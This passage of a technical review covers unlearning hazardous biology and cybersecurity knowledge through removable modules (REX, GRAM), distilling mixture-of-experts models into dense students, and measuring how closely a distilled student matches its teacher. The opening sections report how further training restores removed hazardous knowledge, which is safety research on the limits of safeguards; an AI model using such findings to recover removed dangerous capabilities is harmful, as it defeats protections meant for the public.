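Jin and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training on 250 million tokens of instruction data, with life-science material left out. With REX, they reattached the new experts for this training and deleted them again at the end. These are the biology hazard scores afterwards:

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.0 | 84.5 | 78.8 |
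| RMU | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |
| REX, experts deleted before training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| REX, experts deleted after training | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

RMU, tuned separately as a competing method, had been the best of nine unlearning baselines on Qwen3.5, at 44.1%. After training it was back at 78.3%, while REX rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. NPO had the lowest baseline score after training, 76.0%, but it had removed little in the first place. Jin and colleagues think the model keeps sending text related to the hazardous subject to the new experts, so removing them also removes most of what it relearns.

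This protects a developer who does all the training and deletes the experts last. If someone downloads the finished model and trains it further, it has no new experts to absorb the relearning. The third row is the closest measurement of that case. Qwen3.5 rose to 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% it scored after deletion without cleanup, and Intern-S2 rose to 64.6%, compared with 64.3%. In these two models, ordinary training seems to have reversed the effect of the cleanup but not of the deletion. Gemma kept more of the cleanup's effect, as did all three models on cybersecurity.

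After training, REX had the lowest hazard score of any usable method in all six experiments. Its lead over the best baseline was 19.5 to 33.2 points on biology but only 1.5 on cybersecurity with Gemma. For authorised users, who have the new experts attached, the models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below originals that had received the same training.

Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM with instruction training. REX suggests it would be safer to keep the modules attached until that training is finished.

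### Two standards of comparison

Roland and colleagues compare GRAM with a filtered model, which never trained on the subject. This is a demanding standard because it detects knowledge left in the shared parameters. If half of the virology had ended up there, GRAM would score well above the filtered model even with the module removed. The comparison is also expensive, since it requires training the filtered model, and matching that model doesn't show that all knowledge of virology is gone, because a filtered model may still learn or infer a good deal about it from general text.

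Applying this standard to Qwen3.5 would require repeating its original training, so Jin and colleagues compare the model with and without its new experts. The difference in scores shows what the experts contribute. It cannot show that the rest of the model is safe, because the difference can be large even when much of the knowledge remains there. The absolute score without the experts is more informative about safety, particularly its distance from the 25% expected from guessing.

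The two methods also use different tests, so their figures cannot be ranked against each other. GRAM's scores measure how well a model predicts specialist papers, which are mostly ordinary words. REX's scores come from multiple-choice questions, which a model could fail because the cleanup disrupted how it answers, even if it still has the knowledge. Neither test involves a realistic task, and neither paper reports how often the reduced model gives the same answers as the model it should match.

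### Missing and wrong labels

Filtering depends on accurate labels, so gradient routing could surpass it when labels are poor or missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, and both ended with a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to remove. GRAM let every module learn from the unlabelled half and scored 0.60 on those subjects, though its score on general text was also slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). This is another example of absorption. The virology module had learned from labelled papers, so it also took up most of what the model learned from unlabelled ones.

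A missing label is easier to handle than a wrong one. If a classifier marks a virology paper as general text, GRAM trains the core on it with the virology module usually switched off, so absorption is unlikely to work. The missing labels in the experiment were also random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a hazardous passage in an otherwise harmless document. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because it used a real classifier and still gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping general knowledge than filtering did. Developers could also treat every uncertain document as unlabelled.

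REX avoids the labelling problem by using an existing collection of hazardous text and treating a large set of educational web pages as general text. Any relevant biology on those pages would still train the original experts. Jin and colleagues did not measure how much this matters.

### Dangerous abilities made of harmless ones

Both methods require a subject that someone can identify in the training data. But a dangerous ability may combine ordinary chemistry, laboratory skills and good planning, each of which has many harmless uses. There may be nothing to label, because the combination need not appear in any single document. Removing all of this knowledge and these skills would ruin the model for legitimate work, and the 20-point loss on biology and health questions in Qwen3.5 shows how quickly the damage appears. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with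 general knowledge for any method to separate.

A capable model might also infer the missing knowledge or learn it from documents that a user supplies. When a reader of Roland and colleagues' work raised this, one reply was that removal still helps because the user has to provide a large amount of specialist text, which the developer can watch for. That works when the model runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic has also mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but nobody can monitor the text people give a model once they have downloaded it.

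## Converting a mixture of experts into a dense student

A mixture of experts does little computation on each token but has to keep every expert in memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the main model that Kim and colleagues converted, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses about 3.3 billion of them on each token. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 61 gigabytes, while those of a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters take up less than 7. EMO can also save memory, but only for one subject at a time, and the result is still a mixture of experts.

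The memory saving is smaller when the models are running, because attention stores keys and values for all the text so far, and these take about the same space in both. With 32 texts of 4,096 tokens each, the dense model used a third of the MoE's memory instead of a ninth. It also generated text about 1.5 times as fast.

### Earlier conversions

When Hinton and others presented distillation in 2015, they softened the teacher's probabilities by dividing its scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 normally give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With a temperature of 2, they give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student learns more about the less likely answers.

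Early attempts to distil an MoE into a dense model made little use of the experts' weights. Switch Transformer's developers copied its attention layers and other matching parts into the student but trained the student's MLP layers from scratch. Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *One Student Knows All Experts Know*, also used the experts' weights. In their best-known variant, they split each expert's weight matrix into components, kept the largest, and combined those from all the experts into one matrix of ordinary size. They then distilled the student from the whole MoE.

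On ImageNet, a photograph classification test, their student scored 78.4%, compared with 76.9% for an ordinary dense model and 79.5% for the MoE, so it kept about three fifths of the MoE's advantage. On four language tests, it kept 88%. Kim and colleagues call their work the first end-to-end study of this kind of conversion, but Xue and colleagues had used the same two stages four years earlier on much smaller models.

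### Eight experts side by side

Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token. Kim and colleagues convert it as follows:

1. **Score.** Run the MoE on 512 passages from Wikipedia and give every expert an importance score.
2. **Choose.** In each layer, keep eight experts that are important and differ from each other.
3. **Join.** Put their neurons side by side in one dense layer. Each expert has 768 neurons, so the new layer has 6,144.
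4. **Rescale.** Multiply each expert's output by 1/8, since there is no longer a router to weight it.
5. **Distil.** Train the dense model on web pages to match the MoE's next-token probabilities.

The student gets an exact copy of everything outside the expert layers, including attention. The third step joins the eight rescaled experts into one dense layer, the reverse of dividing a dense layer into experts, so the joined layer computes exactly their sum.

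In the best version, an expert's importance is the average probability that the router gives it on the tokens it receives, multiplied by the typical size of its output. An expert that receives few tokens can therefore score highly if the router gives it a high probability on those tokens.

### Why the determinant favours variety

If two experts do nearly the same thing, keeping both wastes half of their space. Kim and colleagues therefore score whole sets of experts. With $I_i$ for the importance of expert $i$ and $f_i(t)$ for its output on token $t$, they fill a table with the entries

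$$\mathcal{K}_{ij} = \sqrt{I_i I_j}\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[f_i(t) \cdot f_j(t)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over tokens. A diagonal entry is large if the expert is important and has large outputs. An entry off the diagonal is large if two such experts tend to produce similar outputs. The method looks for the set $S$ with the highest value of

$$\log \det(\mathcal{K}_S + \lambda I)$$

Here $\mathcal{K}_S$ is the part of the table for the experts in $S$, and $\lambda I$ adds a constant to its diagonal.

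Suppose we can keep two of three experts, and A and B are near-duplicates:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Ranking the experts one at a time would select A and B. For two experts, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the square of the entry they share. Leaving out $\lambda$, A and B score 1.0 × 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09, while A and C score 1.0 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.40. The method therefore keeps A and C. (Including $\lambda$ makes the scores closer but doesn't change the choice.)

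There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, so the method adds one expert at a time, always the one that raises the determinant most.

### Results for 350 configurations

Kim and colleagues compared 350 configurations (7 × 2 × 5 × 5), combining seven scoring methods, two ways of rescaling, five numbers of experts to keep (8, 16, 32, 64 or all 128) and five ways of sorting the kept experts into eight groups. When they kept more than eight experts, they averaged the weights within each group.

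The researchers measured the perplexity of all 350 configurations before any training. For each of the 35 pairs of scoring and grouping methods, they used 0.3 billion tokens to distill only the configuration with the lowest perplexity. They then tested the students on five sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 30%.

The scoring method mattered most. It changed average accuracy by 5.7 points, from 36.9% with the worst method to 42.6% with the best, while the grouping method made a difference of only about 1 point. The three methods based on how often the router uses an expert did worst. They tend to select experts that help a little with many kinds of text, and many of these experts overlap. The best single student, at 43.4%, was made by using the determinant and copying eight experts without averaging any.

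Perplexity before distillation was a poor guide to performance afterwards. With one scoring method, averaging 16 experts into eight groups gave a perplexity of 2,002, while copying eight experts gave 6,334. After distillation, however, the copied experts scored 42.5% and the averaged ones 40.5%. The best of the 350 configurations may therefore be one the researchers never distilled.

### The gap to the teacher

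The researchers trained four of the students for longer, on about 4 billion tokens:

| Model | Average accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| Eight varied experts | 58.1 | 46.1 |
| Experts chosen by frequency | 53.5 | 32.7 |
| Pruned dense model | 51.8 | 26.6 |
| Teacher's attention, random MLP layers | 45.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not converted | 66.6 | 62.6 |

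The best student is 21.6 points behind the MoE and has lost 43% of the MoE's margin over guessing. Qwen3-1.7B, an existing dense model with about half as many parameters, also scores much higher than the student. Kim and colleagues note that this isn't a controlled comparison, and they expect that finding the method's limit would take tens of billions of tokens. For now, someone who only wants a good small model would do better to download an existing one.

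Multiple-choice scores also overstate how usable the student is. When the researchers asked it to reason in writing about 567 MMLU questions, 54.5% of its answers were incoherent or stuck in a loop, and 37.6% were correct. It solved 12% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The teacher had been trained to follow instructions, but the student did not learn to do so because it was trained only on web pages.

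The pruned model in the table started as Qwen3-32B, a dense model with about as many parameters as the whole MoE. Kim and colleagues deleted its least important parts until about 3.4 billion parameters remained, then distilled it from the original. The MoE's student scored 6.3 points higher than the pruned model. Training was 1.6 times as fast with the MoE as the teacher, which uses only about 3 billion parameters to compute its probabilities, while the dense teacher uses all 32 billion.

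The MoE student's advantage is probably smaller than 6.3 points, because the researchers pruned the dense model in a single step. Pruning usually works better in stages, with some distillation after each. In the runs on 0.3 billion tokens, pruning in stages raised the pruned model's score from 33.3% to 40.2% and cut the MoE student's lead from 10.1 points to 3.2. The researchers did not try staged pruning with 4 billion tokens.

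### Fixed weights in place of a router

A router chooses experts and weights separately for each token. The new dense layer always adds up the same eight experts with the same weights $\alpha_g$, so for a token with vector $x$ its output is

$$y_{\text{dense}} = \sum_{g=1}^{8} \alpha_g\, f_g(x)$$

Suppose expert A outputs 10 and expert B outputs 0 on each of two tokens. If the router gives A a weight of 0.9 on the first token and 0.1 on the second, the MoE outputs 9 and then 1. The dense layer weights the experts the same way on every token, so it has to output the same number both times, and the best compromise is 5.

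Distillation can fix some of this by changing expert A until it responds differently to the two tokens. But the eight experts also have to replace the other 120, and they now run on tokens that the router would never have sent to them. This is probably why the joined model is almost useless before training, with a perplexity of about 5,000.

A student can also learn from experts that the router would normally leave out. Kim, Chu and Yang (2025) found in *Every Expert Matters* that running more of the teacher's experts during distillation improved the student, even when it did not improve the teacher. Running 16 experts instead of eight raised the student's score by 0.7 points, but running all 128 lowered it by 1.6.

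The conversion also worked better when the teacher was EMO, whose experts had learned to work in small groups. Its student scored 39.3%, compared with 35.7% for the student of an ordinary MoE with the same design and training data.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, the usual version, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, is the forward KL. The reverse KL swaps them:

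$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

Forward KL penalises a student heavily for missing something the teacher considers likely. Reverse KL penalises it heavily for producing something the teacher considers unlikely. The difference matters when a small student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher has two good continuations and one bad one:

| | Good | Good | Bad | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
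|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student, which covers both good continuations but picks the bad one 30% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow student, which almost never picks the bad continuation but gives almost no probability to one of the good ones.

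Kim and colleagues used forward KL. When they tried reverse KL, the student's accuracy fell by 6.2 points. Reverse KL gives almost no signal about a token if the student gives it a probability near zero, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. There are probably many such tokens when the student has just lost 120 of its 128 experts.

### Training on the student's own text

A student trained only on text it did not write never learns to recover from its own mistakes, a problem that VIPER addresses for decision trees. On-policy distillation is the equivalent of VIPER's loop for language models. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

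Developers usually use reverse KL for on-policy distillation, which trains on text the student writes, and forward KL for training on the teacher's text. Either divergence can be computed on either kind of text, so several groups have tested all four combinations, with conflicting results.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, distilled models with 8 billion parameters into a model with 1 billion on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Forward KL gave an average accuracy of 71–73% whether or not the student trained on its own text. Reverse KL gave 35–72%, depending on the text and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Training on its own text consistently helped the student only on a harder version of the arithmetic task.

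Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, found the opposite on mathematics problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter student. Reverse KL raised accuracy by 2.5 points on average, and using the student's text raised it by 1.8. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also favours reverse KL. There, training with forward KL on the student's own text collapsed, although Piskorz and colleagues had found that combination reliable.

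The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Reverse KL was much more sensitive to it in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, which used rates 20 to 100 times as high as Zhao and colleagues'. Answer length probably matters too. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the first 128 tokens of each answer, the two kinds of text gave almost the same results, but when they trained on up to 4,096, the student's text did better by 3.6 points. The answers in Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments averaged at most 135 tokens.

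The studies agree more closely on how the divergence affects variety. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL raises the student's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, and reverse KL lowers it, whichever text the student trains on. In Zhao and colleagues' longer runs, reverse KL brought entropy close to zero, and many students kept generating text until they reached the 8,192-token limit. A mixture weighted towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy and avoided this problem.

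On-policy distillation also takes more compute, because the student must generate new text throughout training, while the teacher's text and probabilities can be stored and reused. For a converted MoE, it probably makes sense to begin with existing text, as Kim and colleagues did, and switch to the student's own text once the student can generate coherent text.

### A teacher that sends only a few probabilities

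On-policy distillation also requires a lot of data to pass between the models. A vocabulary can contain 250,000 tokens, and the teacher would have to send a probability for each one at every position. In practice it often sends only the few highest, plus the probability of the token that the student wrote. Ignoring all the other tokens trains the student toward the wrong distribution, while relying only on the token the student wrote gives updates that are correct on average but individually very noisy.

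*ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise by treating all the unsent tokens as one extra option. Suppose the teacher sends its top four tokens, which have a total probability of 0.98, and the student gives the same four a total of 0.96. The student then puts 0.04 on all other tokens, twice as much as the teacher. Training can correct this at every position without knowing the unsent tokens' individual probabilities. When the student writes one of the unsent tokens, a smaller correction accounts for which one it was.

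An earlier method, HETS, corrects for the unsent tokens only when the student writes one, and the correction is then large. Even when the top tokens cover 98.4% of the probability, the student writes an unsent token more than 460 times in a 30,000-token answer. In a run that distilled Qwen3.5-27B into a 4-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues' method raised the student's average score on four mathematics tests from 42.9% to 50.1%, while HETS raised it to 45.7%. The teacher scored 74.0%.

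They also tracked how probable the student's text was under the teacher, using the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the student's token at position $t$, and $p$ is the teacher's probability for it given the question and the earlier tokens. During the mathematics run, the figure fell from 0.46 to 0.36 nats, so the teacher's typical probability for a student's token rose from 63% to 70%. With HETS, the figure levelled off at about 0.385 nats.

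The teacher's negative log-likelihood on the student's text is a useful sign of whether the student's writing is becoming more like the teacher's, but it doesn't measure whether their answers agree. It equals the average reverse KL on that text plus the student's entropy, so the student can lower it just by writing more predictable text, which reverse KL encourages.

In another of their experiments, the teacher was an MoE, an instruction-trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The student was Qwen3-4B, an existing dense model, so it inherited none of the MoE's experts. Its average on four science and coding tests rose from 31.0% to 44.2%, close to the teacher's 48.0%. Most of the gain came from on-policy distillation in general, since the simplest version already reached 42.5%. The tests differ from Kim and colleagues' and the student was already capable, so the scores can't be used to tell which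 approach transfers more. They suggest that when a good dense model of the right size exists, distilling into it is a practical alternative to building one from experts.

### What happens to the separate experts

A trained dense student no longer has experts that a developer can remove or replace. Just after the eight chosen experts are joined, they still occupy separate blocks of neurons, and a developer could delete one. But every block runs on every token, and distillation adjusts all the blocks together without anything to keep their roles separate. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the blocks remain separable after training. Dividing the dense layer into experts again, as MoEfication does, would produce new groups that might not match the original experts.

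This matters most if the MoE kept hazardous knowledge in removable experts. A student distilled with those experts attached could learn the knowledge throughout its weights, leaving the developer no module to delete. Deleting the experts first and distilling from what remains is safer. A developer who wanted to offer versions with and without virology would then have to distil a separate student for each.

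## Measuring whether a student behaves like its teacher

In most work on distillation, including Kim and colleagues' work on dense students, researchers judge a student mainly by its test scores. When they measure its agreement with the teacher directly, they often find less than the scores suggest.

### Identical networks that disagree

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled image classifiers into students of the same design, so each student could in principle copy its teacher perfectly. In an easy case, where the teacher was a small network that recognised handwritten digits with about 85% accuracy, the student came close. After training on the teacher's probabilities for hundreds of thousands of images, it chose the same digit as its teacher on over 99% of test images.

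With a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80% even when the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the training set. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it did not copy the teacher exactly. As the researchers added more, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

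Agreement and accuracy rose together when the teacher was instead a group of three networks, whose averaged predictions are more accurate than one network's. With a group of five, the best training method reached 86% agreement.

Even 86% agreement overstates how much the student copied, because two accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students the same way, but from an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

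Part of the problem is that training doesn't find the right weights. In a test with a smaller network, student and teacher agreed on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student's weights part of the way from random values to the teacher's final weights. Starting a quarter of the way along made little difference, but a student that started three eighths of the way along reached nearly 100% agreement.

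### Agreement and the amount of training data

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained students in pairs. One learned from the correct labels and the other from the teacher's probabilities, with the same design and the same images. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Images, as a share of the teacher's | Accuracy with labels | Gain from distillation |
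|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | +2.1 |

The researchers also measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than its partner did. This difference correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy across several datasets and amounts of data. Agreement never reached 100%, even in a test with up to 20 times as many images as the teacher had seen. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion. They conclude that most of the benefit of distillation comes with closer agreement, but that perfect agreement is unnecessary.

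The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student that becomes more accurate will agree more with an accurate teacher even if it doesn't copy it. The CIFAR-100 teacher was about 74% accurate. With 10% of the images, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 35% to 61%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the share of images that both got right would still rise from 26% to 45%. Comparing each student with an unrelated teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would show how much of the extra agreement comes from copying.

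### Two views of agreement

One view is that agreement with the teacher matters little if the student does the task well. Someone who wants a model that does arithmetic with little compute needs correct answers, whether or not the teacher would have given them.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, support this view with experiments on language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They tested whether student-teacher agreement correlated with student performance on 14 sets of mathematics and common-sense questions. The correlation was statistically significant on only two sets, both arithmetic, where it was negative (−0.63 and −0.37). Students whose written reasoning more closely resembled the teacher's did no better.

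However, "performance" in these correlations seems to mean the gain from distillation, not the final score. A student that already agrees with its teacher on almost everything has little to gain, which could produce a negative correlation even if copying helps. The teacher's probabilities did matter. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy noise to the teacher's scores, one student's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

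The other view is that agreement is essential when a developer wants to justify trusting the student with evidence about the teacher. Suppose a hospital has tested the teacher for a year and found dangerous advice in 0.1% of cases. If the student gives the same advice as the teacher in 86% of cases, the hospital knows only that the student's rate of dangerous advice is at most 14.1%, since the student's advice could be dangerous in every case where the two differ.

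Stanton and colleagues make a similar argument about robustness and calibration. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. When they distilled groups of networks, the student that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

The two views apply to different situations. A developer who tests the student thoroughly can ignore the teacher, but one who relies on the teacher's test results needs to know how closely the student's behavior matches the teacher's.

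### A game with a judge

Agreement is hard to define for long written answers, because two good answers rarely match word for word. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, instead measures how well a judge can tell the two models apart. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers define security through a similar game:

1. A hidden coin flip selects either the teacher or the student.
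2. The judge sends up to $q$ prompts and receives the selected model's responses.
3. Using at most an amount $t$ of computation, the judge guesses which model it was.

The judge's advantage is the distance between its success rate and that of a random guess:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A judge's advantage ranges from 0, when the judge does no better than chance, to 0.5, when the judge is always right. Hasan calls a student indistinguishable up to $\varepsilon$ if no judge in a stated class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ on a stated distribution of prompts.

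A small enough $\varepsilon$ would let the hospital reuse its evidence about the teacher. Consider a judge that sends one prompt and guesses "student" if the response is dangerous and "teacher" otherwise. If the teacher gives dangerous responses at a rate $h_T$ and the student at a rate $h_S$, this judge is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - h_T) + \tfrac{1}{2}h_S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_S - h_T)$$

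The judge's advantage is therefore half the difference between the student's and teacher's rates. If the class includes this judge, the student's rate can exceed the teacher's by at most $2\varepsilon$, or 0.2 percentage points when $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

### Before and after distillation

Hasan tested two pairs of models. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was the teacher for one with 0.5 billion, and a Llama model with 3 billion was the teacher for one with 1 billion. Hasan trained LoRA adapters for the students on the text of their teachers' responses, without using the teachers' probabilities.

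The 5,000 prompts came from templates in ten categories, including coding, summarising, ambiguous requests and requests near the boundary of what a model should refuse. Hasan used 4,000 for training and kept 1,000 for testing.

Two of the judges were small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify a prompt and response as the teacher's or the student's. A third judge, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, saw responses from both Qwen models to the same prompt and had to pick the teacher's. The table gives each judge's advantage against the original small model and against the distilled one:

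| Models | Judge | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DistilBERT | 0.278 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | RoBERTa | 0.084 | 0.053 |
| Llama | DistilBERT | 0.149 | 0.045 |
| Llama | RoBERTa | 0.157 | 0.001 |
| Qwen | Llama, comparing two responses | 0.158 | 0.081 |

Distillation made the students harder to identify in every row, though RoBERTa's results on Qwen varied too much between runs for the difference to be meaningful. Hasan also compared the responses by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a vector. The Qwen student's similarity to its teacher rose from 0.788 to 0.862, and the Llama student's rose from 0.814 to 0.874. A judge can still often recognise the Qwen student, which these scores alone wouldn't show.

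Language models that compare two texts often favour whichever comes first, so Hasan showed the judge each pair in both orders. The last row counts only the pairs where the judge chose the same response twice, which were 64% of the pairs before distillation and 53% afterwards. On the other pairs, the judge picked the same position both times, so it was right once and wrong once. Leaving them out makes both students look easier to identify than they were across all the prompts. If we include them, the judge's advantage falls from 0.102 before distillation to 0.043 afterwards.

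After distillation, this judge did best on prompts about style and format, prompts with typing errors or unusual wording, and technical questions. It performed close to chance on summaries and general questions.

### Limits of the judges and prompts

Hasan's definition covers every judge in a class, but an experiment can try only a few. The results therefore show that the students are at least this easy to identify. A better judge might do better, and all three judges used here are weak by 2026 standards.

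A poor judge can also make a student look perfect. RoBERTa was right on 49.9% of the responses from the Llama models after distillation, with almost no variation between runs. In a breakdown by category, 13 of the 20 accuracies for the distilled students were exactly 50.0%. A judge that gives every response the same label would also score 50%, so the judge probably failed in some of these cases.

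The advantage also depends on how many responses the judge sees. The judges in the table decided from one response or one pair, while the definition allows $q$ prompts. DistilBERT identified which Qwen model had produced a single response with 59.8% accuracy. If its accuracy is the same for both models and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 responses from one model would be right about 98% of the time, raising the advantage from 0.098 to 0.48. A figure for indistinguishability is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses used.

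Even for one response, an advantage of 0.098 gives a $2\varepsilon$ allowance for dangerous responses of 19.6 percentage points. That is too large for much of the evidence about the teacher to apply to the student.

The test prompts also limit the claim, because they came from the same templates as the training prompts. Hasan designed them to cover many kinds of behaviour, not to represent what people ask. Real users' prompts might make the student easier to identify.

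A judge can also miss disagreements because it can't determine what the teacher would have answered. If someone asks for a name for a cat, the teacher might suggest "Felix" and the student "Oscar" in the same style. A student can also give the right answer but be easy to identify because its formatting is different. Developers therefore need direct comparisons of the decisions they care about. The Qwen student and its teacher made the same decision about whether to refuse on 86.1% of prompts after training on 500 responses, and on 87.6% after 4,000. Over the same range, similarity in meaning rose from 0.834 to 0.862.

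### Comparing a coding agent's actions

An agent's final result leaves out most of its behaviour. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents by the actions they took while fixing bugs in real software. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a Qwen model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing such work, so the comparison includes a student and its teacher.

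Oderinwale reduced each run to a sequence of actions such as searching, reading a file, editing and running a test. An algorithm then repeatedly merged the most common neighbouring pairs into single units, so that a habit such as editing and then testing could become one item in the vocabulary. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the shares of each item in two agents' actions, and let $m$ be the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the agents differ:

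$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(m) - \frac{H(p_a) + H(p_b)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 if the two agents use the items in the same proportions and 1 if they have no items in common. If one agent divides its actions equally between reading and editing, and the other only reads, the divergence is 0.31.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student | 0.250 |
| Different generations of the same model family | 0.518 |
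| The same model in two harnesses | 0.533 |

The student was closer to its teacher than any other two agents were to each other. Compared with the other agents, the teacher ran a test straight after creating a file 9.7 times as often, and the student 6.0 times as often. But the student was also one of the two easiest agents to recognise for a classifier that identified agents from their action patterns with 85.7% accuracy. Its actions were less varied than the teacher's, with an entropy 0.41 bits lower.

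There is no comparison with the Qwen model before it learned from Claude's records, so nobody can tell how much of the similarity came from distillation and how much from using the same harness on the same kind of task. Hasan's tests of the original small models provide this kind of baseline.

The divergence also pools all the runs, so two agents could have the same habits overall but act differently on every bug. The student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's action patterns, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. This is only slight evidence for Oderinwale's suggestion that imitating the teacher's procedure might help the student succeed.

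### The spread of possible answers

The variation in a language model's answers to the same question can be a useful sign of its uncertainty. Suppose a teacher answers "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%, while its student always answers "A". Their most likely answers agree, but the student has lost the teacher's uncertainty. A test that compares sampled answers would even score this student above a perfect copy of the teacher, because the student would match the teacher 60% of the time and the copy only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

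Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found this kind of narrowing when they distilled GPT-2 into a smaller model on biomedical questions. Each student trained on one sampled response per question, and its responses varied less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei explain that the student sees only one of the teacher's possible answers to each question.

In another experiment, however, they trained 20 students from the same starting weights on the same teacher responses, and the students' responses varied negligibly more than the teacher's. Narrowing may therefore depend on how researchers generate the training responses and measure the variation.

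Training on several responses per question helped somewhat. Cui and Pei measured how well variation in the student's responses tracked variation in the teacher's, using a correlation score where higher is better. The score rose from 0.071 with one response to 0.138 with five, and to 0.152 when they also weighted the teacher's and student's estimates by their reliability. Fine-tuning the student directly, without distillation, gave 0.151, so the best method only recovered what ordinary distillation had lost.

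Students trained in the same way can also differ from each other. When Cui and Pei slightly changed the student's starting weights, its responses became less similar to the teacher's and the differences between students grew. A measurement of one student may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

### What 3,000 matching answers establish

Suppose a developer gives teacher and student 3,000 random prompts and finds no disagreement. If the true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that would still give it a 5% chance is

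$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on at most about 0.1% of such prompts, or 1,000 in a million. To lower this limit to one in a million, the developer would have to test about 3 million prompts and find no disagreements.

The limit is much weaker for rare subjects. If 1% of the prompts are about medicine, the test contains about 30 of them, and 30 matching answers only limit the disagreement rate on medical prompts to about 10%. The 3,000 prompts also give no information about kinds of input that the sample excludes. If they are all in English, the models could still disagree on every prompt in Arabic. An attacker can search for such inputs, and only a proof that covers them can rule out a disagreement.

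Hasan's test prompts don't meet the conditions for this calculation, because prompts from the same template are not independent samples of what users ask. Developers could estimate the overall rate from a random sample of real requests, and add separate tests for rare but important cases.

### Reporting what distillation loses

Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that developers should publish the differences they find between student and teacher. Papers on distillation often treat a similar test score as evidence that the student has kept the teacher's other abilities, such as knowing when not to answer or citing the right source. Wang calls this the retention assumption and points out that the conclusion doesn't follow, because training and testing compare only some of a model's behaviour and the rest can change freely.

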